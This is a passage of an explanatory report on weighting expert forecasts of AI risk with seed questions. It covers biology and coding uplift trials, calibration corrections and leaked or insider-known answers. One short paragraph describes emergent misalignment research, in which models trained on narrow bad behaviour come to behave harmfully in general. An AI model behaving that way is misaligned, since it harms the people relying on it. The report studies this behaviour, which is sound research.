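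Forecasters can also expect a milestone soon and still think it will mean little. ForecastBench is a benchmark on which the institute compares AI systems' forecasts with a standard that superforecasters set in 2024. In the fifth survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that standard by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many who gave early dates thought the win would mean little, partly because the institute tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one would eventually pass by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in that reading, but the comments come from the panelists.

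In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had reached parity with superforecasters. Dominus (2026) disputes this in *The Copier Line*. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets, and Dominus found that none of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard had reliably beaten that price. An analyst would have to decide whether parity counts as winning, and might then reward people who gave early dates for an event they considered unimportant.

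### Questions that the panel itself will settle

The institute resolves some questions by the panel's later opinion. The eighth survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as outperforming skilled professionals at an affordable cost, and panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists. The median expert said 80% and, assuming it happens, expected it in 2050. This kind of question suits concepts that no published statistic measures. Unlike the reciprocal scoring in the 2022 tournament, it relies on what people will say after they have seen what happened, so facts have some influence on the answer.

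Such wording is easy to misinterpret, as happened with a question in the first survey. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for actual progress. The average expert's estimate for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as the chance that it would happen.

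The blogger titotal separated three questions that this report had mixed up: how likely rapid progress is, how likely it is that rapid will be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will choose it. The panelists had to answer the question about the share. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to say so anyway. The share she should expect is

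0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

Under the squared-error scoring that the institute uses for this question, 36% is also her best answer. If she instead answered 23% and had the same opinion of the panel, she would believe that rapid progress was only about 4% likely. The published 23% could therefore reflect quite different beliefs, depending on what respondents thought of their colleagues and whether they noticed what they were being asked. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages and did not end with a reminder, and at least one superforecaster admitted that he had not noticed.

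The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the white paper and its forum post, *Introducing LEAP*, so that they now refer to the share of panelists. Ezra Karger defended the format to titotal, saying that he wanted a question the institute could eventually score and that he trusts the panel's verdict more than any single expert's. A panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what his peers will say. Karger also replied that the white paper had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that titotal's point had no large effect on the results.

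These are good reasons to ask the question, but not to ask it alone. Titotal suggests first asking experts directly how likely each scenario is, then asking what the panel will say, which gives the analyst a belief to report and a forecast to score. The institute has also committed to running the panel for only "at least three years", so the 2030 vote depends on an extension, and experts must guess who will still be on the panel to vote.

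### Correcting a whole panel

If nearly everyone on a panel errs in the same direction, weighting the experts can't help much, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest estimates. An analyst can instead measure how far the whole panel has been off in the past and adjust its answer. Bright Line Watch has done this with its political scientists, who forecast threats to American democracy such as election violence.

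Little compared forecasts of 69 such events with what happened. The experts gave them an average probability of 45%, but only 22% occurred. Little then fitted a smooth curve that converts the experts' median probability for an event into the rate at which events with similar medians had occurred. The curve leaves very high medians almost unchanged but lowers 70% to 41% and 50% to 14%. The table gives the Brier scores (lower is better).

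| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Individual experts, corrected | 0.14 |
| Median of the experts | 0.17 |
| Median of the experts, corrected | 0.10 |

The gain is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because Little seems to have fitted and scored the curve on the same events. Taking the median and correcting it each helped, and doing both helped most.

In July 2026, Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) applied the correction to new forecasts by 568 experts. The corrected forecast gave a 14% chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive Senate or governor races would refuse to concede that year. Forecasters on Metaculus gave 17%, and three AI forecasting systems gave between 26% and 42%. However, the correction curve is based on earlier years, which may be a poor guide to this period. Of 37 threats that Metaculus tracks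 for 2025 and 2026, 11 had already happened by August. If the political scientists' pessimism has become more justified, the curve will lower their forecasts too far.

Correcting a panel is more practical than weighting its members, because the analyst doesn't have to follow individuals for years and no expert is excluded. But weights can use differences between experts that a single correction curve ignores. In Little's data, the experts with the lowest opinion of American democracy made the worst forecasts, scarcely better than always saying 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, found almost no link between accuracy and opinion on a disputed question in the 2022 tournament. However, every event in Little's set was bad and most did not happen, so anyone who gave low probabilities would score well. Seed questions about AI harms would favor optimists in the same way for as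 long as disasters stay rare.

With AI, the analyst must also choose which past errors to correct for, and that choice can determine whether the estimate of catastrophe rises or falls. If AI experts overestimate bad events as the political scientists did, their estimates of catastrophe should come down. But the panel's median expert underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, and the median estimate of catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow. Correcting for underestimated progress would therefore raise the estimate.

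Little's curve would not help much at the low probabilities that matter here. When individual experts gave an event less than a 10% chance, their average forecast was 5% and the events happened 3% of the time. A record of 69 events is too small to show whether a forecast of 2% should have been 0.2%. Bright Line Watch had a similar problem with a conditional forecast. Its experts gave a 27% chance that, if a losing candidate refused to concede, the refusal would keep the winner from taking office on time. Bright Line Watch thinks that is too high, but didn't correct it because it had no record of earlier forecasts of that type. The AI panel's estimates of catastrophe under rapid progress are also conditional, and the panel has no such record either.

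## Predicting unpublished experiments, with a laboratory trial as the main case

The questions in the institute's monthly panel take a year or more to resolve, but an experiment that researchers have run and not yet published can settle a seed question within weeks. Outsiders can't look up the result, and the experiment may measure something that the risk estimate depends on. Such a result counts as a prospective seed even if the data already exist, like the unpublished vaccination figures in Hanea and Nane's example.

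### A trial with 153 beginners

Specialists on biological weapons have long disagreed about how much laboratory work an untrained person could do with a language model's help. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models how such help could affect risk. In its model, AI might raise the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also help them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Written tests of AI models do not measure the share of graduates who could make such a pathogen.

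Active Site, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do in biology, ran a randomized trial of a closely related question in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with almost no laboratory experience were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence representing part of the work of producing a virus. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

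Four people with models (5.2%) and five with the internet only (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The model group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but, as with the core sequence, none of the differences was statistically significant. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* warns that, with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the main result.

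### What 77 forecasters expected

Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, the month the trial ended. The institute then asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the share of each trial group that would complete the core sequence (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table gives the median forecasts and the rates the trial's planners had assumed when they decided how many people to recruit. The ratios in the last column are one median divided by the other.

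| | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest, which they had not done on the AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, and virologists were furthest off. This order is fairly uncertain because the groups were small. When Parry and colleagues resampled the forecasters, the order held in a little more than 75% of the samples. None of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant at the 5% level.

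The planners had consulted experts and run pilot tests, but they too expected far more successes than they got. Knowing the tasks well apparently did not help people judge how beginners would do. A virologist who has done a procedure hundreds of times may no longer see which steps are hard for a newcomer, though the forecasts can't show whether that was the reason.

The trial was a much stronger test of the forecasters' views of beginners than of their views of AI. If 30% of beginners could complete the sequence with the internet alone, as the median virologist thought, the chance of five or fewer successes among 76 people would be less than one in a million. But all the forecasters could still defend their views of how much the models help. Hong and colleagues put the ratio between the two groups' success rates at 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every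 ratio in the table. They calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The choice of question therefore determines which group looks most accurate. The superforecasters did best on the share of beginners who succeed. On the ratio between the groups, the virologists' 1.3 is closest to the outcome. It is also close to the ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task that Hong and colleagues later estimated by pooling all five tasks. This comparison is rough because a ratio of two medians isn't the same as the median forecaster's ratio. Using the same trial, an analyst who wanted to know which experts understand what AI adds might have given the virologists more weight, while one who asked about success rates would have given them less.

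### Accuracy on the trial and estimates of an outbreak

The institute then did something close to performance weighting. It scored everyone on 12 questions that the trial had settled, using a rule that rewards ranges that are both accurate and narrow, and selected the top fifth. These 15 people were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. Parry and colleagues admit that this cut-off was arbitrary, though they tried others.

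All 12 questions concern one trial, so a single surprise, such as beginners finding the work harder than expected, would affect many of them. If the surprises on every pair of questions had a correlation of 0.5, the 12 questions would be equivalent to at most 12 / (1 + 0.271 × 0.5 × 11), or about 4.8, independent seeds under Calleo's upper limit for the classical model.

Everyone had also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, this time knowing the trial's result and one another's forecasts.

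| Median chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 | Before the result | After the result |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| The 15 most accurate on the trial | 0.18% | 0.10% |

Of the 65 people who answered twice, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell only slightly, and Parry and colleagues' own figures for the first median differ by as much. Their text gives 0.3% for all 77 forecasters, but according to a footnote, one of their charts shows 0.2%.

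Weighting by accuracy would have lowered the estimate from 0.3% to 0.18%, a small change compared with the disagreement among the forecasters. The middle half of all first-round estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, it still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. Forecasters who predicted the trial about equally well could differ by a factor of 70 on the risk because a large outbreak also depends on how many people want to cause one, whether they get caught, and how far the disease would spread, none of which the trial measured.

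Telling everyone the result moved the panel's median about as far as keeping only the best forecasters would have. An experiment that bears on the target both tests the experts and provides evidence about the target, and experts will probably object less to hearing a result than to having their answers dropped because of it. An analyst can use the experiment both ways by collecting answers to the seeds and the target, scoring the seeds, revealing the result, and then asking about the target again. The institute followed that order, so its data can be used to calculate all four medians in the table above.

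Parry and colleagues report that the middle half of the outbreak estimates covered a notably narrower range in the second round. Panelists saw the result and the other forecasts together, so either could have caused the narrowing, and estimates that converge after panelists read each other's answers are not necessarily more accurate. Panelists agreed most closely on what a repeat of the trial with 2026 models would find. The median forecast for the group with models was 7%, and the middle half of forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. In a group of 77, each person counts for 1.3 percentage points, so half of the panel agreed to within about one participant.

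A repeat in 2026 would now be a poor seed for these forecasters because their central estimates are nearly identical. It could only distinguish those who gave suitably wide ranges from those who did not. An analyst who plans to use a series of experiments as seeds has to collect forecasts for several of them before revealing the first result.

The panel did think a different result would matter. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate of the probability of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecasters expected a fivefold gain in laboratory success to only about double the risk. If half of the participants succeeded, the estimate would be 1.3%.

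### A virology test that researchers ran because of the forecasts

An earlier elicitation on the same subject erred in the opposite direction. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3% for 2028. The survey then described 13 abilities that language models might gain and asked how each would change the estimate. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of written questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The median expert said the risk would be 1.5% if models did that.

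Most participants did not expect a model to match the top team of virologists on the test until after 2030. Because the experts had attached so much risk to this threshold, the researchers had virologists take the test and compared their scores with the models' scores. OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team in April 2025, within months of the survey. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also reports that models had probably met another of the 13 conditions, a strong performance on long written answers about biological threats.

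This episode had everything a seed needs except the scoring. The experts answered before anyone knew how models compared with the teams, the researchers then produced the answer, and the experts' own forecasts had linked the question to the target. An analyst could copy the procedure by asking for forecasts first and running the test a few weeks later, without having to find a team with an unpublished result. Written tests are also fairly cheap. METR (2026) estimates that the virology test cost about $0.4 million to create, against $1.9 million for the laboratory trial, and running an existing test on a new model costs far less.

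However, the question would have needed a different form. The survey asked when models would reach the threshold, and most people expected a date after 2030. An expert whose 5% quantile lay after 2025 missed, so most of the panel probably would have missed together, which does little to rank them. A better form would ask what percentage of the questions the best model would answer correctly on a stated date, and what percentage the best team would. Experts can be wrong about these percentages by different amounts. Their answers would also show whether they had expected too little of the models or too much of the virologists, and only the first is an error about AI.

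Seed questions based on the virology test would have favored experts who expected the fastest progress, while seeds based on the laboratory trial would have favored those who expected beginners to get little out of the models. Both findings can be true because a model can answer an expert's question perfectly and still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. Hong and colleagues give this as one explanation for the gap. An analyst of biological risk therefore needs both kinds of seed. The two surveys used different panels, so it isn't known how many experts would have done well on both.

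The experts' conditional forecasts also deserve less trust than they first seem to. In 2025 the median expert said that a model able to match the virologists would raise the yearly risk to 1.5%. When the institute surveyed its second panel later that year, models had been able to do this for months, yet the median estimate was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader kind of disaster. The panels differed, and some members of the second may not have known about the test. But experts seem to have found the threshold more alarming as a hypothetical than after a model had crossed it. A seed question's link to the target often rests on conditional forecasts like these.

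### Forecasts of a trial of coding tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Before it knew the result, METR asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict how allowing AI tools would change the time a task took.

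| | Change in time per task when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Outcome | 19% more |

This question has good features as a seed. According to the instructions, the trial was only partly complete and METR did not know the answer either, so nobody could have leaked it. The experts also received a description of the design and the projects. But the sheet said that 25% of the programmers had used the main AI tool before, and the true figure turned out to be 44%. Experts who relied on the sheet started with a wrong fact, as AI Digest's respondents did.

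The payment rule was also flawed, as the researchers acknowledge. They asked experts for the time without AI divided by the time with AI, so the true answer was about 0.84. They typically paid $50 multiplied by one minus the squared error, with a minimum of zero. Someone who forecast a 38% cut in time (a ratio of about 1.61) would have earned roughly $20, and someone who forecast no effect about $49. Because every error of 1 or more earns nothing, an expert who thinks a very large speedup is possible can expect to earn more by stating something other than their best guess.

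The average economist and the average machine-learning specialist were almost equally wrong, so an analyst could not have used the trial to decide which field to trust. The programmers' forecasts of how long a task would take had a correlation with the actual times of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They could tell a long task from a short one, but they were wrong about whether AI would make it shorter. If an analyst had tested them with seeds such as "How long will this repair take you?", the analyst would have judged them reliable and missed the error that mattered, which was about the effect of AI.

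METR's later findings make the 2025 figure harder to use. METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these numbers unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the tasks on which AI helps most were often missing. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably reduced participation. It believes the true speedup is larger than the trial found, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

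An expert who forecast a 20% cut in time was 39 points off the first trial's result and two points off the second trial's figure for the returning programmers. The first comparison is the fair one, because the question concerned the tools of early 2025. But using it to give that expert a low weight on a question about 2027 would penalize a forecast that was perhaps only a year early. Anyone who had asked a panel to predict the second trial would have a seed question whose answer METR itself does not believe. The resolution rules for such a question should specify in advance what happens if the researchers disown their result.

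### Experiments on the models themselves

Neither trial tested how an AI system might go wrong on its own, which is the subject of many elicitations on AI risk. The 2025 work on emergent misalignment comes closer, and it included a survey of researchers' predictions. Emergent misalignment is when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in general. A seed question in this style would describe the training and ask what percentage of the model's answers to unrelated questions a judge will rate as harmful.

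Experiments like this have practical advantages over trials with people. Researchers need no volunteers, and they can vary the training data or model size to get many results from one design. They can also collect the forecasts before running the experiment. Related results would surprise forecasters in the same way, so the analyst would need several unrelated designs. An expert's skill at these questions might also be narrow. Someone who has trained many models could be good at predicting how a model's habit spreads from one subject to another but have no particular insight into whether a company would notice the problem before release.

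### Few experiments, and the surprising ones stand out

Unpublished trials with people are too rare to fill a seed set. METR reports that four people worked full time for more than a year on the laboratory trial. Ten trials of that size would cost about $19 million and take more than 40 years of labor. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, mainly to check whether benchmarks predict real effects. Even at that rate, an analyst would wait five years for ten independent results. But AI companies and government institutes test models all the time, and some might let a panel forecast the results before publishing them. An analyst could mix two or three of these trials with cheaper tests and ordinary questions about the coming months.

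Experts can also look more overconfident than they are because surprising results are more likely to become well known. Suppose researchers collect expert forecasts for 40 experiments and the experts' 90% ranges are exactly right, so four results fall outside them. If all four surprises become famous and only ten of the other 36 do, an analyst who uses the famous results as seeds will find 29% of the answers outside the ranges and conclude that the experts are badly overconfident. Analysts can avoid this by picking the experiment before its result exists, as the institute and METR did. Both results are now well known partly because they contradicted the forecasts, so anyone who reads about the two trials today and concludes that experts overrate AI is relying on a selected sample.

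The experts' errors may also follow a general pattern that has little to do with AI. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tended to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments. Someone who always predicts that an intervention will do nothing would then score well without knowing the subject. In the coding trial, a forecast of no change would have missed by 19 points, while the economists' average missed by 58. As with trend lines, an analyst should score that rule alongside the experts. If it beats most of them, high scores on the seeds mainly reflect skepticism, which will be least useful when an AI system does have a large effect.

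Researchers may change an experiment after the experts have answered. Active Site lowered the pass mark for one of the three core tasks to a fifth of its original value after the trial ended, but before the analysts knew which participants had used models. The change was reasonable, since the supplies the team provided made the original mark impractical, but it raised the success rate forecasters were supposed to predict. The seed should name the version of the criteria that counts, and the research team should agree to calculate the result under that version even if it publishes a result under another.

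Results are also specific to the models tested. METR notes that companies released four new leading models while the laboratory trial was running, and two of them became available to participants partway through. This matters less for scoring experts than for policy, because an expert can show good judgment about old models as well as new ones. But a correct forecast doesn't show whether the expert's reasoning will hold for newer models. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and that 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine. An expert who forecast a low success rate because beginners use models badly may be right for longer than one who forecast it because models make mistakes, since next year's models may make fewer.

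The main result can't distinguish between these two experts, but narrower questions about the same trial can. An analyst could ask what share of the models' answers on a given task will contain an error, and what share of participants will ever send the model a picture. Active Site kept records of what participants typed and searched for, so it could answer both questions with little extra work.

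## Seed answers that experts can look up or already know

METR told the people forecasting the result of its coding trial that it did not know the result itself, so nobody could have passed it on. Few seed questions about AI have answers that nobody knows. An expert can often find the answer with a search engine or a language model, or may already know it from working at an AI company or an organization that tests models. In either case, the expert's answer is not evidence of good judgment, but the classical model still scores it as if it were.

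### What three known answers are worth

Ben, the badly calibrated expert in the earlier example, missed six of ten answers and got a calibration score of 0.002. If he knew three of those six answers and set his medians exactly on them, his counts would become 2, 5, 2 and 1, and his score would rise to 0.19, about a hundred times as high. If he set one of those three medians slightly below the true value, the counts would be 2, 4, 3 and 1, and the score would be 0.31.

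The information score can rise sharply too. Suppose all ten answers are percentages between 0 and 100, and both Ben and Anna normally give ranges like 30, 50 and 70, which score 0.55. When Ben knows that an answer is 50%, he can give 49.9, 50 and 50.1, which scores 5.27. If he does this on three of the ten questions, his average score rises from 0.55 to 1.97. Each further tenfold narrowing of a range adds about 2.1 to the score for that question, without limit.

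| | Ben knows no answers | He knows three, medians exactly on them | He knows three, one median slightly low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration score | 0.002 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Ben's weight in a panel with Anna | 0.2% | 45% | 57% |
| Pooled median on the target question | 15 | 24 | 42 |

The last row uses the earlier target question, to which Anna answered 5, 15 and 25 and Ben answered 40, 50 and 60. Ben knows no more about that question than before. His higher calibration score alone would have given him 19% of the weight, and his very narrow ranges account for the rest of his share. Calibration usually dominates the weights, but Anna's and Ben's calibration scores are now close enough for information to matter.

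An analyst can look for experts who knew a seed answer by comparing information scores on each question. If the whole panel gave narrow ranges, the question was probably easy. If one person's range was a hundredth as wide as everyone else's and still contained the answer, that person probably knew it. The check works poorly when someone knows the answer but gives only a moderately narrow range, out of caution or to hide that they know it.

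### Answers within reach of a search

New breakdowns of existing data, such as Colson's breastfeeding average, used to be a fairly safe substitute for questions that experts could look up. Finding that average took knowledge of the data and time to work on it. An expert with a current language model that can browse the web and run code may now be able to get it while reading the next question. Obscure seed answers are therefore easier to find than they used to be, unless the underlying data are private. Much of the data on AI models is public, including many test results and the models' transcripts.

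The traditional safeguard against looking up answers is a supervised session, in person or on a video call, in which experts answer without devices. Questioning 20 experts individually for two hours each takes 40 hours of an analyst's time, which is manageable. A less obvious drawback is that experts work without the tools they would use if the question mattered to them. The best forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments owed part of their success to looking things up, and a closed-book session does not measure that skill. It also does not stop experts from recalling answers they already know.

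Experts can use any tool to answer a prospective seed, but a search can still find someone else's forecast. Prediction-market prices are the obvious forecasts to copy. When Dominus checked, no forecaster on ForecastBench had reliably beaten them, so an expert who copied them would look as good as the best forecasters there. The analyst can avoid questions that have a busy market, or record the market price on the day the expert answers and score it as an extra panelist. Answers that closely follow the price are little evidence of the expert's own forecasting skill.

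### Language models that have seen the answers

Researchers who test language models as forecasters face the same problem, because a model can have the answer to an already resolved question in several ways. They have still tried using resolved questions, which also tempt anyone writing seed questions, because these provide hundreds of scores in an afternoon, while new questions take months.

An AI model's training data may include news reports of the outcome it is asked to forecast. Researchers try to prevent this by using only events after the training data's cutoff date, though that date is often approximate. If the model can search the web, researchers limit it to pages published before the question opened, but old pages may contain later edits or links to newer headlines. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose a set of questions that had all resolved by 2026 includes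 "Will this company's chief executive leave before 2030?" The answer must be yes, because the question could not resolve to no until 2030.

In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, announced a forecasting system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that had done about as well as crowds of experienced forecasters on past questions. Danny Halawi, who had built such systems, then ran it on a newer set of questions, and it did clearly worse than the crowd. Critics suspected that the system had seen answers to the original questions through its search tool or training data. A different mix of questions could explain part of the gap, so we can't tell how much any leak raised the original score. But the episode shows why a good score on resolved questions isn't enough to establish forecasting skill.

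The Forecasting Research Institute designed ForecastBench to avoid this problem by using only questions whose answers do not exist when a model submits its forecasts. The institute therefore has to keep writing new questions and waiting for them to resolve.

A panel of people puts the analyst at a further disadvantage, because researchers can look up when a model's training data end but have no published cutoff date for what an expert has read.

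### Insiders on prediction markets

People bet money on future events, including the release of AI models, on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi. Some of them seem to have known the outcome. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI fired an employee who, according to an internal investigation, had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". The Information also reported the firing. Neither names the person or the bets.

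A criminal case against a Google software engineer gives more detail, though it concerns data on what people searched for, not AI models. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo with fraud and money laundering. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket over seven weeks in late 2025, after looking at confidential company data, and made about $1.2 million. No court had tested these allegations when prosecutors announced them. *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (OPB, 2026) describes the case as the second known federal prosecution over prediction-market trades.

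CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* reports that a Google spokesperson said the employee had used "a tool available to all employees". An analyst checking which panelists could have seen an answer would have missed this employee by excluding only the people who worked on the product.

Other bets look suspicious, but nobody has publicly traced them to company staff. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes accounts that bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December 2025. The company released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 together. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as likely to come from inside OpenAI. According to Gizmodo, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date of the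 ChatGPT browser in the 40 hours before its unveiling. Anyone who searches thousands of past bets for good timing will find some lucky ones, and outsiders can act on rumors, but luck is a less likely explanation for 13 new accounts betting within 40 hours.

Analysts use seed questions to decide how far to trust an expert on other questions, and they will learn the seed answers anyway. Someone who knows that a launch is planned for next Thursday may have no better idea than anyone else of the chance of an AI-caused disaster in 2030. Prediction markets have a different purpose. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, once praised the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market", and that argument has some force for a market because an informed bettor moves the price toward the truth.

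The bets also show which seed questions to avoid. Launch dates are the worst, because many people at the company know them and some choose them. A new model's scores on the day of its release are nearly as bad. AI Digest's survey questions about OpenAI's own risk ratings had a similar flaw, because OpenAI's staff decided the answers.

### Who has seen the FrontierMath problems

Experts with inside knowledge of a benchmark can know more than its scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, the set of very hard mathematics problems used in AI Digest's survey. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and has access to the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI was still finalizing that set, for which OpenAI would get the problems without the solutions.

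The dispute was mostly about disclosure. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the funder, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with them. In a reply on the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, it added that a "verbal agreement" barred the use of the problems in training. Neither organization has confirmed anything that shows OpenAI broke the agreement.

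A seed question can be compromised even if everyone kept that agreement. A developer that holds the problems can test an unreleased model on them, and its staff then know a score that other forecasters have to guess. In AI Digest's survey, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 40 points higher among people who answered after OpenAI announced o3's result than among those who answered before. Anyone who had seen the result early would have had an advantage without being better at forecasting.

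Access is also unequal between companies. Epoch AI can't share the commissioned problems with other parties without OpenAI's written permission, so a researcher at a rival company can't privately test a model on the same set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* still lists exclusive OpenAI access to part of the benchmark after the June 2026 corrections. Epoch AI's staff run the tests and see scores before anyone else, so they shouldn't answer these questions either.

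An analyst could ask only about the problems whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have. This would prevent OpenAI from training on the solutions, but its mathematicians could still work out some answers and estimate the score. With fewer problems, the score would also depend more on luck. If a model would solve 40% of such problems on average, its score would have a 95% range of about 26% to 54% on 50 problems, compared with 34% to 46% on 300.

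### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Against lookup | Against inside knowledge | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised session without devices | Strong | None | Experts lose their usual tools |
| Obscure or newly calculated quantity | Weaker each year | Some | Hours of work per seed, often less relevant |
| Prospective seed | Strong | Weak if the answer depends on one company | Months of waiting, dropouts |
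| Unpublished result | Strong | Strong, outside the research team | Few available, expensive to create |
| Declared conflicts | None | Depends on honesty | Little money, some awkwardness |
| Dropping a seed for those who know the answer | Only if they admit it | Only if they admit it | Fewer seeds, so a weaker test |

Dropping a seed when an expert declares a conflict helps that expert, because a shorter test is easier to pass. If Ben admits that he knew three answers, his other seven have counts of 2, 2, 2 and 1 and a calibration score of 0.14, well above the 0.002 he would have earned on ten honest answers. The analyst can partly correct for this by scoring Anna as if she too had answered seven questions, which gives Ben 14% of the weight. This is much better than 45% but still far above 0.2%.

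Dropping seeds with known answers for the whole panel keeps the test the same for everyone, but it becomes impractical when panelists know different answers. If ten panelists each knew the answers to two seeds, with no overlap, none of a 20-seed set would remain.

Experts should declare whether they have seen the figure, or unpublished data from which someone could work it out. They should declare this before seeing any scores. Asking only "Do you work on this product?" would have cleared an employee who found the figure in a tool open to the whole company. If experts could skip questions freely, they could avoid the ones they find hard and look better calibrated than they are. It is safer to fix a rule in advance that nobody answers seeds about an employer, a client or an organization whose tests they help to run.

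More than a fifth of the experts on the institute's monthly panel came from the AI industry, so this rule would affect many of them. To score those experts, the analyst would need enough seed questions about other organizations. The simplest approach would be to include several that aren't directly about any AI company, such as questions on electricity use or cybercrime losses.

### When inside knowledge is expertise

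Excluding everyone with private knowledge would exclude many of the people who understand AI systems best. An engineer who has spent a year testing unreleased models knows how quickly they improve, what they still fail at and which safeguards work. Analysts consult such people about AI risk because of this knowledge. It is a problem only when it includes the answer to a seed question.

One way to separate judgment from recall is to ask a question that the expert's understanding should help with but whose answer the expert can't have seen. On the earlier model question about Anthropic's revenue for January to March 2027, a member of the company's finance team could copy from internal plans. On the question about Nvidia's data-center revenue, the same person would know what one customer intends to spend and would have to estimate the total from that, so a good range would be a sign of judgment.

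If an insider does well on questions about their employer and badly on the others, only the others should count. Suppose someone's 90% ranges contain all ten answers about the employer and four of the ten about its rivals. If the person were equally good at both, a split favoring the employer this strongly would happen by chance only about once in 185 times. It would still not prove that the person had seen the numbers, because people may understand their own company better. That understanding would deserve weight if the target question were about the company's safety procedures, for example, but not if it were about the whole industry.

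The analyst can also help separate inside information from understanding by asking for the same quantity one month and twelve months ahead. A leaked figure helps with the first answer and hardly at all with the second, while someone who understands why the figure is rising should beat outsiders on both. Knowledge of a company's plans will help for a year or so. It is useful for a risk estimate over the same period but helps little with estimates for 2040.

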